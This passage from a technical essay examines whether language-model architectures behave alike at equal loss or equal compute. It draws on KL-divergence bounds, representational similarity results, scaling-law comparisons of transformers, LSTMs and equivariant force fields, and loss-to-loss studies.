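Users mostly see whole answers, and excess loss adds up over an answer. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So by the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over a text of $T$ tokens is the sum of the divergences at each step, or $Te$ if the excess loss averages $e$ per token.

At 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total excess loss of 20 nats. The bound is then $2\sqrt{20/2}\approx 6.3$, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound already reaches 1 at 25 tokens. For it to guarantee a distance of at most 0.2 over the whole 1,000-token answer, the excess loss would have to be at most 0.00002 nats per token.

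Models with equal losses can produce long sequences that are easy to tell apart, so this isn't just a weakness of the inequality. If the two coin models each write 1,000 flips, one produces about 600 heads and the other about 400. Someone who guesses which model wrote a sequence by checking whether it has more than 500 heads will be wrong less than once in a billion tries, even though the models' probabilities of heads differ by only 0.2 on each flip.

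Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proved that this kind of worst case is unavoidable for long-run properties of generated text, and also found large drifts in practice. They compared an LSTM-based model and a transformer, both trained on Google Billion Words. On real text, the models were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 29.8 and 28.1 equally likely words, respectively, a difference in loss of 0.06 nats. On text they generated themselves, these numbers rose to 49.4 and 34.7, a difference of 0.35 nats. This example shows that a small difference in loss can go with a much larger one in generated text. Architecture may not be the only cause, since the losses weren't exactly matched and different groups had designed the models. Both models are also very old.

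The guarantee is stronger for short stretches of text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a test that reads real text up to some point, followed by $k$ tokens that are either real or written by the model. Averaged over positions, the test's acceptance rates for the two kinds of continuation differ by at most $\sqrt{ke/2}$, however long the document is. For $k = 10$ and $e = 0.02$ nats per token, the bound is 0.32. Low loss therefore constrains what a model writes over the next phrase, but the constraint weakens as the continuation gets longer.

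### What an average can hide

Excess loss is also an average over tokens, so it says little about skills that rarely matter. Suppose a skill matters on one token in 10,000, and a model without it loses 2 nats there. For instance, it might give the right token a probability of 12% instead of 90%. The average loss then rises by

$$\frac{2}{10{,}000}=0.0002\text{ nats}.$$

The model can make up for this by being 0.0002 nats better on everything else.

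Now suppose there are 1,000 such skills, each of which matters on a different 0.01% of tokens. Model $A$ has learned only the first 500, and model $B$ only the other 500. Each model is missing 500 skills, which raises its average loss by 0.1 nats. If the models are otherwise identical, their losses are exactly equal, even though they share none of these skills. The loss determines how many of these skills a model lacks, but not which ones.

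Experiments have found that a model's average loss can fall while its loss on rare words rises. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that giving an 85-million-parameter model, trained on 30 billion tokens, a larger token vocabulary lowers its loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raises it on the 20,000 rarest. The average falls because the frequent words carry more weight in it. A 450-million-parameter model shows the same pattern.

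A small share of tokens may matter much more than the rest for task performance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues classified about 9% of tokens in natural text as key tokens. Loss on those tokens closely tracked task performance (a correlation of about −0.96 for perplexity, the exponential of the loss), while loss on the other 91% had almost no correlation with it. If that holds generally, a model's loss could rise by 0.1 nats on every key token and fall by 0.01 nats on the others, leaving almost the same average loss but worse task performance.

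The average is still useful. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that aggressively compressing the weights of small language models damaged their ability to define rare words. Across nine compressed models, the increase in perplexity and the loss of this ability had a rank correlation of 0.96. Perplexity was therefore a good guide to the overall amount of damage, but it couldn't show that the models had lost rare-word definitions in particular. The equal-loss version of the claim compares models with the same score, so a correlation across models with different scores doesn't support it.

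Equal losses can even go with different accuracy, because the loss depends on confidence as well as on being right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, considered yes-or-no questions and a model that always has the same confidence $c$ in its answer. If a fraction $a$ of its answers are right, its loss is

$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a loss of 0.611 nats, the same as a model that is right 90% of the time with 55.5% confidence. Someone who uses only each model's preferred answer would see a large difference between them.

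Veličković and colleagues also proved that a transformer can have almost no loss on a text and still get it wrong. The result holds for most of the common ways of encoding position. If such a model copies arbitrarily long prefixes of some sequence of bits with complete certainty, there are other, similar sequences that it fails to copy, and its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. One wrong bit is enough to spoil the copy, but in a 1,000-bit string, giving the correct value of that bit a 1% chance adds only 0.0046 nats to the average loss. They tested this on a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. The results broadly agreed with the theory, although Gemma's were noisy.

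### Equal loss on the data, different behavior elsewhere

As the previous section explained, training data can't constrain a model on inputs that never occur in it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a language whose strings are some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. They gave trained transformers prompts such as *abaa*, which break the rule that no *a* follows a *b*, and checked whether the models still completed them with equal numbers of the two letters. An ordinarily trained transformer did so 43.7% of the time. Two others, trained with an extra term that rewarded this behavior in one and discouraged it in the other, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates.

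All three models were transformers and the differences came from the extra training, so the experiment isn't evidence that architecture changes behavior at equal loss. But the loss couldn't show those differences, so it also couldn't show whether two architectures behaved differently on such prompts. The 43.7% figure supports this concern, because nothing in the data favored that behavior on impossible prompts, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to the inductive bias of the model and its training.

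They also proved a version for prompts that are possible but extremely rare. Given an idealized distribution capable of in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, they constructed another that lacks this ability and is as close as desired in KL divergence. The two distributions agree except after certain long prompts of examples, where the second one swaps the two most likely answers. Longer prompts are rarer, so restricting the swap to longer prompts makes the KL divergence smaller. This is the same calculation as for rare skills, applied to a skill that many users rely on.

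### Similar outputs and similar representations

"Behaving the same" can also refer to what happens inside a model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for the last step of a network. By then the network has turned the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its embedding, and it has another vector $g(y)$, the unembedding, for each possible next token. The prediction is

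$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}.$$

Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and every unembedding by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the dot products unchanged. Two models can therefore make identical predictions with different vectors. An established theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues use as their starting point, shows that this is the only freedom there is, under a condition called diversity. To see why, choose a reference token $y_0$ and take the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

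$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

If two models have the same output distributions, the right-hand sides are equal too. When the vectors have $M$ dimensions, writing this equation for $M$ different tokens gives enough linear equations to solve for one model's embedding in terms of the other's, and the same matrix relates the two embeddings for every context. The equations have a unique solution only if the $M$ difference vectors are linearly independent. Diversity requires this of the unembeddings, and also of the embeddings for some choice of $M$ contexts and a reference context.

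This condition is easy to satisfy when there are many more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens. The two networks can have entirely different architectures as long as they have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in the last layer. So if their predictions are exactly equal, their last layers hold the same information in different coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

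The conclusion does not follow if the predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from any linear relationship. Their construction rearranges the labels. For example, an image classifier's vectors might lie in a plane, with four labels around a circle in the order cat, dog, truck, ship, and each picture's embedding pointing toward its own label. A second model could have the order cat, truck, dog, ship, with each embedding still pointing toward its label. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

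For a picture of a cat, the next most likely labels are dog and ship in the first model, and truck and ship in the second. If the unembeddings get longer while their directions stay the same, both models put more probability on "cat" and less on these other labels. KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it shrinks toward zero, while the arrangements stay as different as before. In a simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly related and 0 if they are unrelated, never rose above 0.001.

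Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed a similar result. Two training runs of the same network had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a correlation of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were not close. The pair is therefore better evidence that equal losses don't imply similar predictions than that similar predictions can come from different representations. It isn't evidence about architecture, because both runs used the same one. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which forces ten classes into a ring and makes such rearrangements more likely.

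### A distance that does guarantee similarity

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Its main ingredient is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y\mid x)}{s(y)}-\frac{\ln p'(y\mid x)}{s'(y)}\right]},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' predictions, and $s(y)$ and $s'(y)$ put their log-probabilities on a common scale. This measures how much the gap between the scaled log-probabilities varies from input to input. The full distance takes the largest value over labels, along with similar terms that compare inputs. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$. In the simulation, this distance stayed near 1.32 while KL divergence nearly vanished, so it does detect the rearrangement.

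The guarantee is weak in practice because it applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. With 1,000 dimensions the limit is 0.0005, while the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55 apart with only two dimensions.

One experiment supports the view that models converge as they get larger. The researchers trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer together under the new distance, varied less from run to run, and had more similar representations. However, the task was artificial and all the networks had the same basic design.

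The follow-up *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small enough KL divergence between two models does guarantee similar representations if no token's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. However, the squared distance between the models' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities) can be up to $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

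They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. Students trained to minimize KL divergence identified the bird class 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. But a linear classifier reading their embeddings identified attributes such as crest color only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% for random guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the figure was 72% to 75%. These students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a small divergence. But it shows that models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well a linear classifier can identify attributes from their embeddings.

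### What is left of the equal-loss version

The equal-loss version of the claim is a theorem when the excess loss is exactly zero. If the diversity condition also holds, the models' last layers must match too, up to a linear map. When the excess loss is close to zero, the models' next-token predictions must still be similar on average, but their long answers, rare skills and internal representations can differ.

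The claim is false as a general statement about models with equal losses above the floor. The coin models are a counterexample, and no theorem about loss alone can establish the claim.

A narrower, empirical hypothesis is that commonly used architectures, trained in the usual way on the same data, tend to behave similarly when their losses match. The counterexamples here don't refute it, because most were constructed deliberately and training might rarely produce such pairs. If the hypothesis is true, different architectures must have similar inductive biases, since equal loss doesn't force them to agree. Testing it requires matching models on loss and then measuring something else, such as how well they retrieve information from a prompt, how well they transfer to new tasks, or how similar their internal features are.

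## Experiments that compare architectures at equal compute

Unlike the equal-loss version of the claim, the equal-compute version accounts for the compute used to train each model. Researchers test it by training each architecture at several compute budgets and comparing the resulting curves.

### From loss curves to compute gaps

Over a wide range of budgets, the excess loss of a well-tuned architecture tends to fall as a power of compute:

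$$e(C)=a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

This is called a scaling law. On a plot with logarithmic axes it is a straight line, where the coefficient $a$ sets the height and the exponent $\alpha$ sets the steepness. Solving for $C$ gives the compute needed to reach a particular excess loss:

$$C(e)=\left(\frac{a}{e}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If architecture $B$ needs three times as much compute as architecture $A$ to reach the same loss, then $A$ has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over $B$.

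Suppose both architectures have an exponent of 0.05, but $B$'s coefficient is 5% larger. $B$ then needs $1.05^{1/0.05}=1.05^{20}\approx 2.7$ times as much compute to reach any given loss. At an excess loss of 0.2 nats, the 5% difference is 0.01 nats, which is easy to overlook on a plot even though $B$ needs about 2.7 times the compute to make it up.

The size of this effect depends on the exponent. The 0.05 comes from *Scaling laws for neural language models*, which fitted the loss without subtracting a floor. Fits that subtract one give exponents of roughly 0.09 to 0.15. With those exponents, making up a 5% difference in loss above the floor takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute.

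Now suppose the exponents differ. $A$ has 0.05 and $B$ has 0.045, and the two have equal losses at some starting budget. After a million-fold increase in compute, $A$'s excess loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and $B$'s to 54%. To match $A$ at that point, $B$ needs

$$\left(10^6\right)^{0.05/0.045-1}=10^{2/3}\approx 4.6$$

times as much compute. An experiment at the starting budget would have found no difference at all. When exponents differ, the compute-equivalent gain is a function of the budget, and a single figure for it means little unless the budget is stated too.

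### Early results on exponents

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the first large study of the subject, concluded that architecture changes a model's error at a given dataset size but not how steeply error falls as the dataset grows. The team, at Baidu, trained networks on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Their word-level language models were LSTMs with two or four layers and recurrent highway networks, which have a different recurrent structure. The exponent that describes how steeply error falls was almost exactly the same for all of them, about 0.0656, although the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one. Two dissimilar speech recognizers also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested that developers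 could save compute by testing architectures on small datasets, since the relative gains should carry over to large ones.

However, these exponents describe how loss falls with data, and two architectures with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents. The best model size grew as the 0.69 power of data for the two-layer LSTM and the 0.78 power for the four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to model size times data, compute grew as the 1.69 and 1.78 powers of data. Dividing the shared data exponent, 0.0656, by these powers gives compute exponents of about 0.039 and 0.037. Over a million-fold increase in compute, this produces a twofold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The study also included no transformers.

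*Scaling laws for neural language models* made a similar argument about the shape of a transformer. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But under the paper's compute law, closing that gap takes up to $1.03^{20}\approx 1.8$ times as much compute.

In the same paper, LSTMs matched transformers on tokens early in the context but not on later ones. This comparison held parameter count fixed rather than compute, which can affect the ranking. Transformers that reuse their layers did slightly better than standard ones with the same number of parameters, but they used more compute per parameter.

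*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) gave evidence that architectures scale differently. The team trained over 100 models at Google, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, to compare the standard transformer with transformer variants, convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers (which mix information across tokens with plain layers instead of attention). For each architecture, they fitted a straight line relating compute to pretraining performance. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. Close variants mostly had slopes of 0.43 to 0.50, a type of convolutional network had 0.32, and Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, had 0.25.

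The best architecture also changed with scale. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which an automatic search had designed, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer (2.45 against 2.47 nats). At the largest size, its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49 nats), even though it used somewhat more compute per pass.

These slopes are not exponents in the sense used above, because every model trained for the same number of steps rather than the best number for its budget. They are also a poor basis for choosing an architecture. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, had a slope of only 0.23, yet its second-largest version reached a lower loss than a standard transformer that used about 50% more compute per pass. Its slope was low partly because it was already good at small sizes, and partly because Tay and colleagues, by their own account, scaled the largest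 version badly.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the compute gap between LSTMs and transformers. They trained three families of models on C4, a public collection of web text. The first was a modern transformer with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The second was a "retro" transformer, with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule changed back to roughly what developers used in 2017. The third was a one-layer LSTM with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 nats from the loss, and fitted power laws to the lowest losses at each compute budget from $10^{16}$ FLOPs upward.

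| Family | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. With these exponents, the ratio grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap to about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. At a 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, they estimated a gap of 352 times, even for a retro transformer trained with a less efficient balance between model size and data.

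The differences among transformers were much smaller. The four modern components together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.33 according to the fitted curves, but by 2.7 according to individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also tested changes one at a time on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. The modern activation function reduced compute by a factor of 1.17, the modern position encoding by 1.44, and moving normalization before each layer's computation by 1.87. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate estimates for the four components predicts a combined factor of 3.55, far more than the 1.33 from the fitted curves. Combining separately published improvements can therefore greatly overstate how much architectures have improved.

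Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents of the two transformers as practically the same, but if the difference between 0.093 and 0.089 is real, it would produce a gap of about 1.9 times over a million-fold increase in compute. The experiments cover too narrow a range of compute budgets to show whether the difference is real or a result of imperfect tuning.

Different scaling exponents also make it hard to define a rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing compute budgets. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. It doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage over those is always about twofold.

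### How reliable is the LSTM gap?

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest LSTM run had 20.5 million parameters and used 40 tokens per parameter. At about six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly $10^{17}$ FLOPs. The fitted LSTM curve reaches an excess loss of 2.5 only at nearly $10^{18}$ FLOPs, so even the 29-fold gap seems to depend on some extrapolation. The 2023 figure requires extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000.

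The evidence that the two architectures reach different losses at equal compute is stronger. At the budget where the transformer reaches 2.5 nats, the LSTM curve is at about 3.1, and this budget is within the range of both sets of experiments.

The extrapolated figures are very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023, which includes a few other improvements, is 3,360 times. When they varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs held fixed, and from 17 to over 2 million with the coefficient held fixed instead.

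The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it had one layer at every size, while the transformers grew from about 2 layers to 16 as they got wider. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and found a higher loss and a lower exponent, but a deeper, carefully designed LSTM might still scale better. They acknowledge that they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and that a thorough search might improve the LSTM's exponent. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, so some of the measured gap may be due to this experience rather than to the architecture.

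The short training sequences, of 128 tokens, probably had the opposite effect and narrowed the gap, because transformers have their greatest advantage on tokens late in a long context. But the LSTM's training updates reached back only 32 tokens, which may have limited what it learned even from short sequences.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and I wouldn't rely on 77 or 352 as a measurement. The direction agrees with the earlier finding about late tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech in which transformers also scaled better than LSTMs.

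### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed results from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, most of them trained by other researchers. They fitted a statistical model that predicts loss from model size, data and year of publication, with an extra factor for transformers. Transformers had 4.6% lower reducible loss than other architectures of the same size trained on the same amount of data. They estimated that other architectures would need 7.2 times as much compute to match this improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

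Here a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and how large depends heavily on the slope of the curve. With an exponent of 0.05, a 4.6% reduction in loss would be equivalent to only about 2.6 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 7.2 because their fitted curves are flatter.

The 7.2 is for a budget of $10^{25}$ FLOPs and Gundlach and colleagues' 7.9 is for tiny models, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't confirm either one. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, Ho and colleagues estimate 6.6, with an interval from 3.2 to 28.2, while Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives 352 at about the same budget.

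Much of this disagreement arises because Ho and colleagues gave transformers a constant factor rather than their own exponent, so their estimate of the transformer's advantage could hardly have grown with scale. Their model also includes a steady improvement over time, which may have absorbed some of the transformer's effect because transformers came later than most LSTMs. The versions they tried with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out results about as well, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether the gap widens with scale.

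Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues wrote that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to it, but that figure comes from an earlier result on English–French translation, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example.

With observational data of this kind, if newer models trained on better text, the statistical model also counts that benefit as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better text from algorithmic progress.

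### Architectures that respect physical symmetry

The clearest evidence that architecture can change the exponent comes from chemistry. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, replacing much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays exactly the same and the forces rotate with it. Some architectures guarantee this symmetry for any weights, a property called equivariance, while others have to learn it from examples.

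In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four architectures on up to 34 million examples from the same dataset. All four pass messages between atoms but build in symmetry to different degrees.

| Architecture | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 28% |
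| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

These differences are far larger than those between language models. With exponents of 0.403 for eSEN and 0.142 for the unconstrained network, the ratio of compute the unconstrained network needs to match eSEN grows about 70-fold for each tenfold increase in eSEN's budget. Equivariant networks often use graphics processors less efficiently, so a comparison in FLOPs could overstate their advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also measured training time in GPU-hours, and the gap still widened with scale.

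They also tried to train the unconstrained network to learn the symmetry. In one experiment, they added a penalty for wrong predictions on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This required about six times as much compute and left the compute exponent unchanged. In another, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, with rotated copies as additional examples. The rotated copies prevented overfitting, but the exponent stayed at about 0.14, and the gap to eSEN kept growing. In these experiments, training on data that demonstrated the symmetry did not work as well as building it into the architecture.

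The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so this comparison alone can't show that symmetry is the cause. However, the exponent also improved within eSEN when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it use more detailed geometric features. Scale is a more serious limitation, because every model had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers because those were unstable on this task. They mention another study in which networks without built-in symmetry caught up when given enough compute and rotated examples. Text has no comparable exact symmetry for an architecture to enforce, so the result doesn't show that language models could gain as much.

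### Where the power law comes from

Because LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers all tend to follow power laws, researchers often suggest that the power laws come from the data rather than the architecture.

The argument starts from the covariance matrix of a dataset, which records how its measurements vary together. Its eigenvectors are independent patterns of variation, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a pattern explains. In large collections of images and text, a few patterns explain most of the variance, and a long tail of finer ones explains the rest. Suppose the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$, and a network learns the patterns in order of size. After it has learned $K$ of them, the remaining error is proportional to

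$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-(1+s)}\approx\frac{K^{-s}}{s}.$$

If the number of learned patterns grows with compute as $C^b$, the excess loss falls as $C^{-bs}$, which is a power law.

$s$ depends only on the data, but $b$ describes how quickly a network turns compute into learned patterns, so it can depend on the architecture. With $s=0.5$, an architecture with $b=0.2$ has an exponent of 0.10 and one with $b=0.1$ has an exponent of 0.05, which are the exponents of Ash and Birch, the invented architectures that have the same limit but need very different amounts of compute to approach it. The coefficient $a$ can also depend on both data and architecture. So even if the argument is right, it explains why different architectures all follow power laws, but it doesn't show that they follow the same one, and it is compatible with LSTMs scaling worse than transformers.

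The argument also depends on a hypothesis. Linear networks provably learn large patterns faster than small ones, but it hasn't been proved that ordinary networks learn in nearly the same way. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs. The loss followed a power law even though the correlations in the data had no power-law structure, so a power law in the data isn't necessary for one in the loss.

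Barkeshli and colleagues also found evidence that data affects the exponent. They trained transformers on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, ending with one that predicts each token from only the previous one, and the exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler. But data alone doesn't determine the exponent, because in the force-field experiments the exponents ranged from 0.142 to 0.403 on the same data.

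### How far the equal-compute version holds

The equal-compute version of the claim is roughly true among well-tuned transformers. Most changes to the transformer since 2017 save less than half the compute, and with a scaling exponent of 0.093, even a twofold saving lowers the excess loss by only about 6%. Some of these savings still matter to anyone paying for a large training run. For example, Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighboring tokens, reduce the number of training tokens needed by roughly 30%.

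*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the exponent can also change within the transformer family. Chen and colleagues looked for changes that make better use of a transformer's depth. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, and in deep networks this vector gets so large that later layers barely affect it. They rescaled the vector at certain points and added back the output of an early group of layers, without adding parameters or noticeable compute. A standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute to match the modified one at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, and 1.25 times as much at $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

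Chen and colleagues got a larger gain by also making the network deeper partway through training, by copying its middle layers. That advantage grew from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range. A 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times the largest budget used in the fit, performed slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. Deepening the network is partly a training method because it changes the design during training, so the rescaling is cleaner evidence about architecture. When Chen and colleagues switched to a more educational selection of web text, scores on other tasks improved by a constant factor, while the benefit of the deeper network still grew with scale.

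These gains could easily have been missed. When Chen and colleagues trained the rescaled network with the best settings for a standard transformer, its loss at one size rose by 0.0078 nats and the improvement in its exponent disappeared. Earlier findings that architecture doesn't affect the exponent may therefore be partly due to not tuning each architecture separately. Differences between architectures can also fail to appear in small runs, so it is risky to rule out a new design based on a small test.

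The equal-compute version of the claim is false across wider families of architectures. LSTMs reach clearly higher losses than transformers for the same compute, and the differences between architectures are much larger on force fields. Nobody has measured the gap between LSTMs and transformers on language at the compute budgets developers use today, and few people would pay to train an LSTM that large only to measure it.

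## Experiments that match loss and then test specific skills

A less efficient architecture can often reach the loss of a better one by training longer. According to the equal-loss version of the claim, the two models then behave the same. Researchers can't settle this mathematically for models above the loss floor, but they can match architectures on loss and compare what the models can do. The two most informative studies seem to disagree, mostly because they tested different skills.

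### Loss-to-loss curves

The best evidence for the equal-loss version comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and measured each one's loss on pairs of datasets. Plotting one loss against the other gives a curve that a model follows as it trains. They changed one thing at a time, such as the data or the architecture, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

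The method extends work by Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, which used a single architecture. The curves have the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the same model's losses on two datasets, and $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models with its training data can reach on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated $E_x$ and $E_y$ from the way each loss fell with compute. They then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ to between 200 and 800 checkpoints for each setup.

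This form follows if both losses obey scaling laws. Suppose that $L_x-E_x=a\,C^{-\alpha}$ and $L_y-E_y=b\,C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute. Eliminating $C$ gives

$$L_y-E_y=b\left(\frac{L_x-E_x}{a}\right)^{\beta/\alpha},$$

so $\kappa=\beta/\alpha$. An architecture that wastes two-thirds of its compute has $C/3$ in place of $C$ in both laws. It moves along the curve more slowly but never leaves it. Loss-to-loss curves can therefore test the equal-loss version even where the equal-compute version is false.

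Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Llama transformer with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million. Their datasets were C4, FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They also included public transformers and Mamba models. They took questions from multiple-choice benchmarks and measured each model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given only the question.

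Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Switching between a transformer and Mamba barely moved it. Changing the tokenizer generally had little effect, although one group of public models did not fit the curve, possibly because they used the same weights to represent input and output tokens. Model size, context length (from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens) and optimizer settings made almost no difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that models with similar losses on the same training data will perform similarly on downstream tests, which is nearly identical to the equal-loss version of the claim.

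### What the matched pairs show

The paper also lists individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. Four of them are useful to compare because they have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, which none of them trained on. HellaSwag tests predicting how an everyday scene continues, PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions. All figures are losses, so lower is better.

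| Model and training data | Own training distribution | FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| Llama, Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.17 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

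On HellaSwag and PIQA, changing the data changes the loss by 0.29 to 0.42, about ten times as much as changing the architecture, which changes it by at most 0.04. Betker proposed a bet on a similar comparison, but wanted to match exam scores and compare written responses.

The last column shows how an average can hide differences due to data. Models trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on MMLU than models trained on the Pile, but the two averages are within 0.1 of each other. Averages can also hide differences due to architecture, and the paper's main comparisons use averaged test losses.

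For example, Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on that dataset, but on ARC-Easy Mamba's loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. This gap is larger than the gap between the Pile and C4 models on the same test. Two slightly smaller models, each with a loss of 2.98, show a similar gap (5.42 for Mamba and 5.78 for Llama). On C4, Llama is slightly better, so Mamba's advantage seems to depend on the combination of architecture and data.

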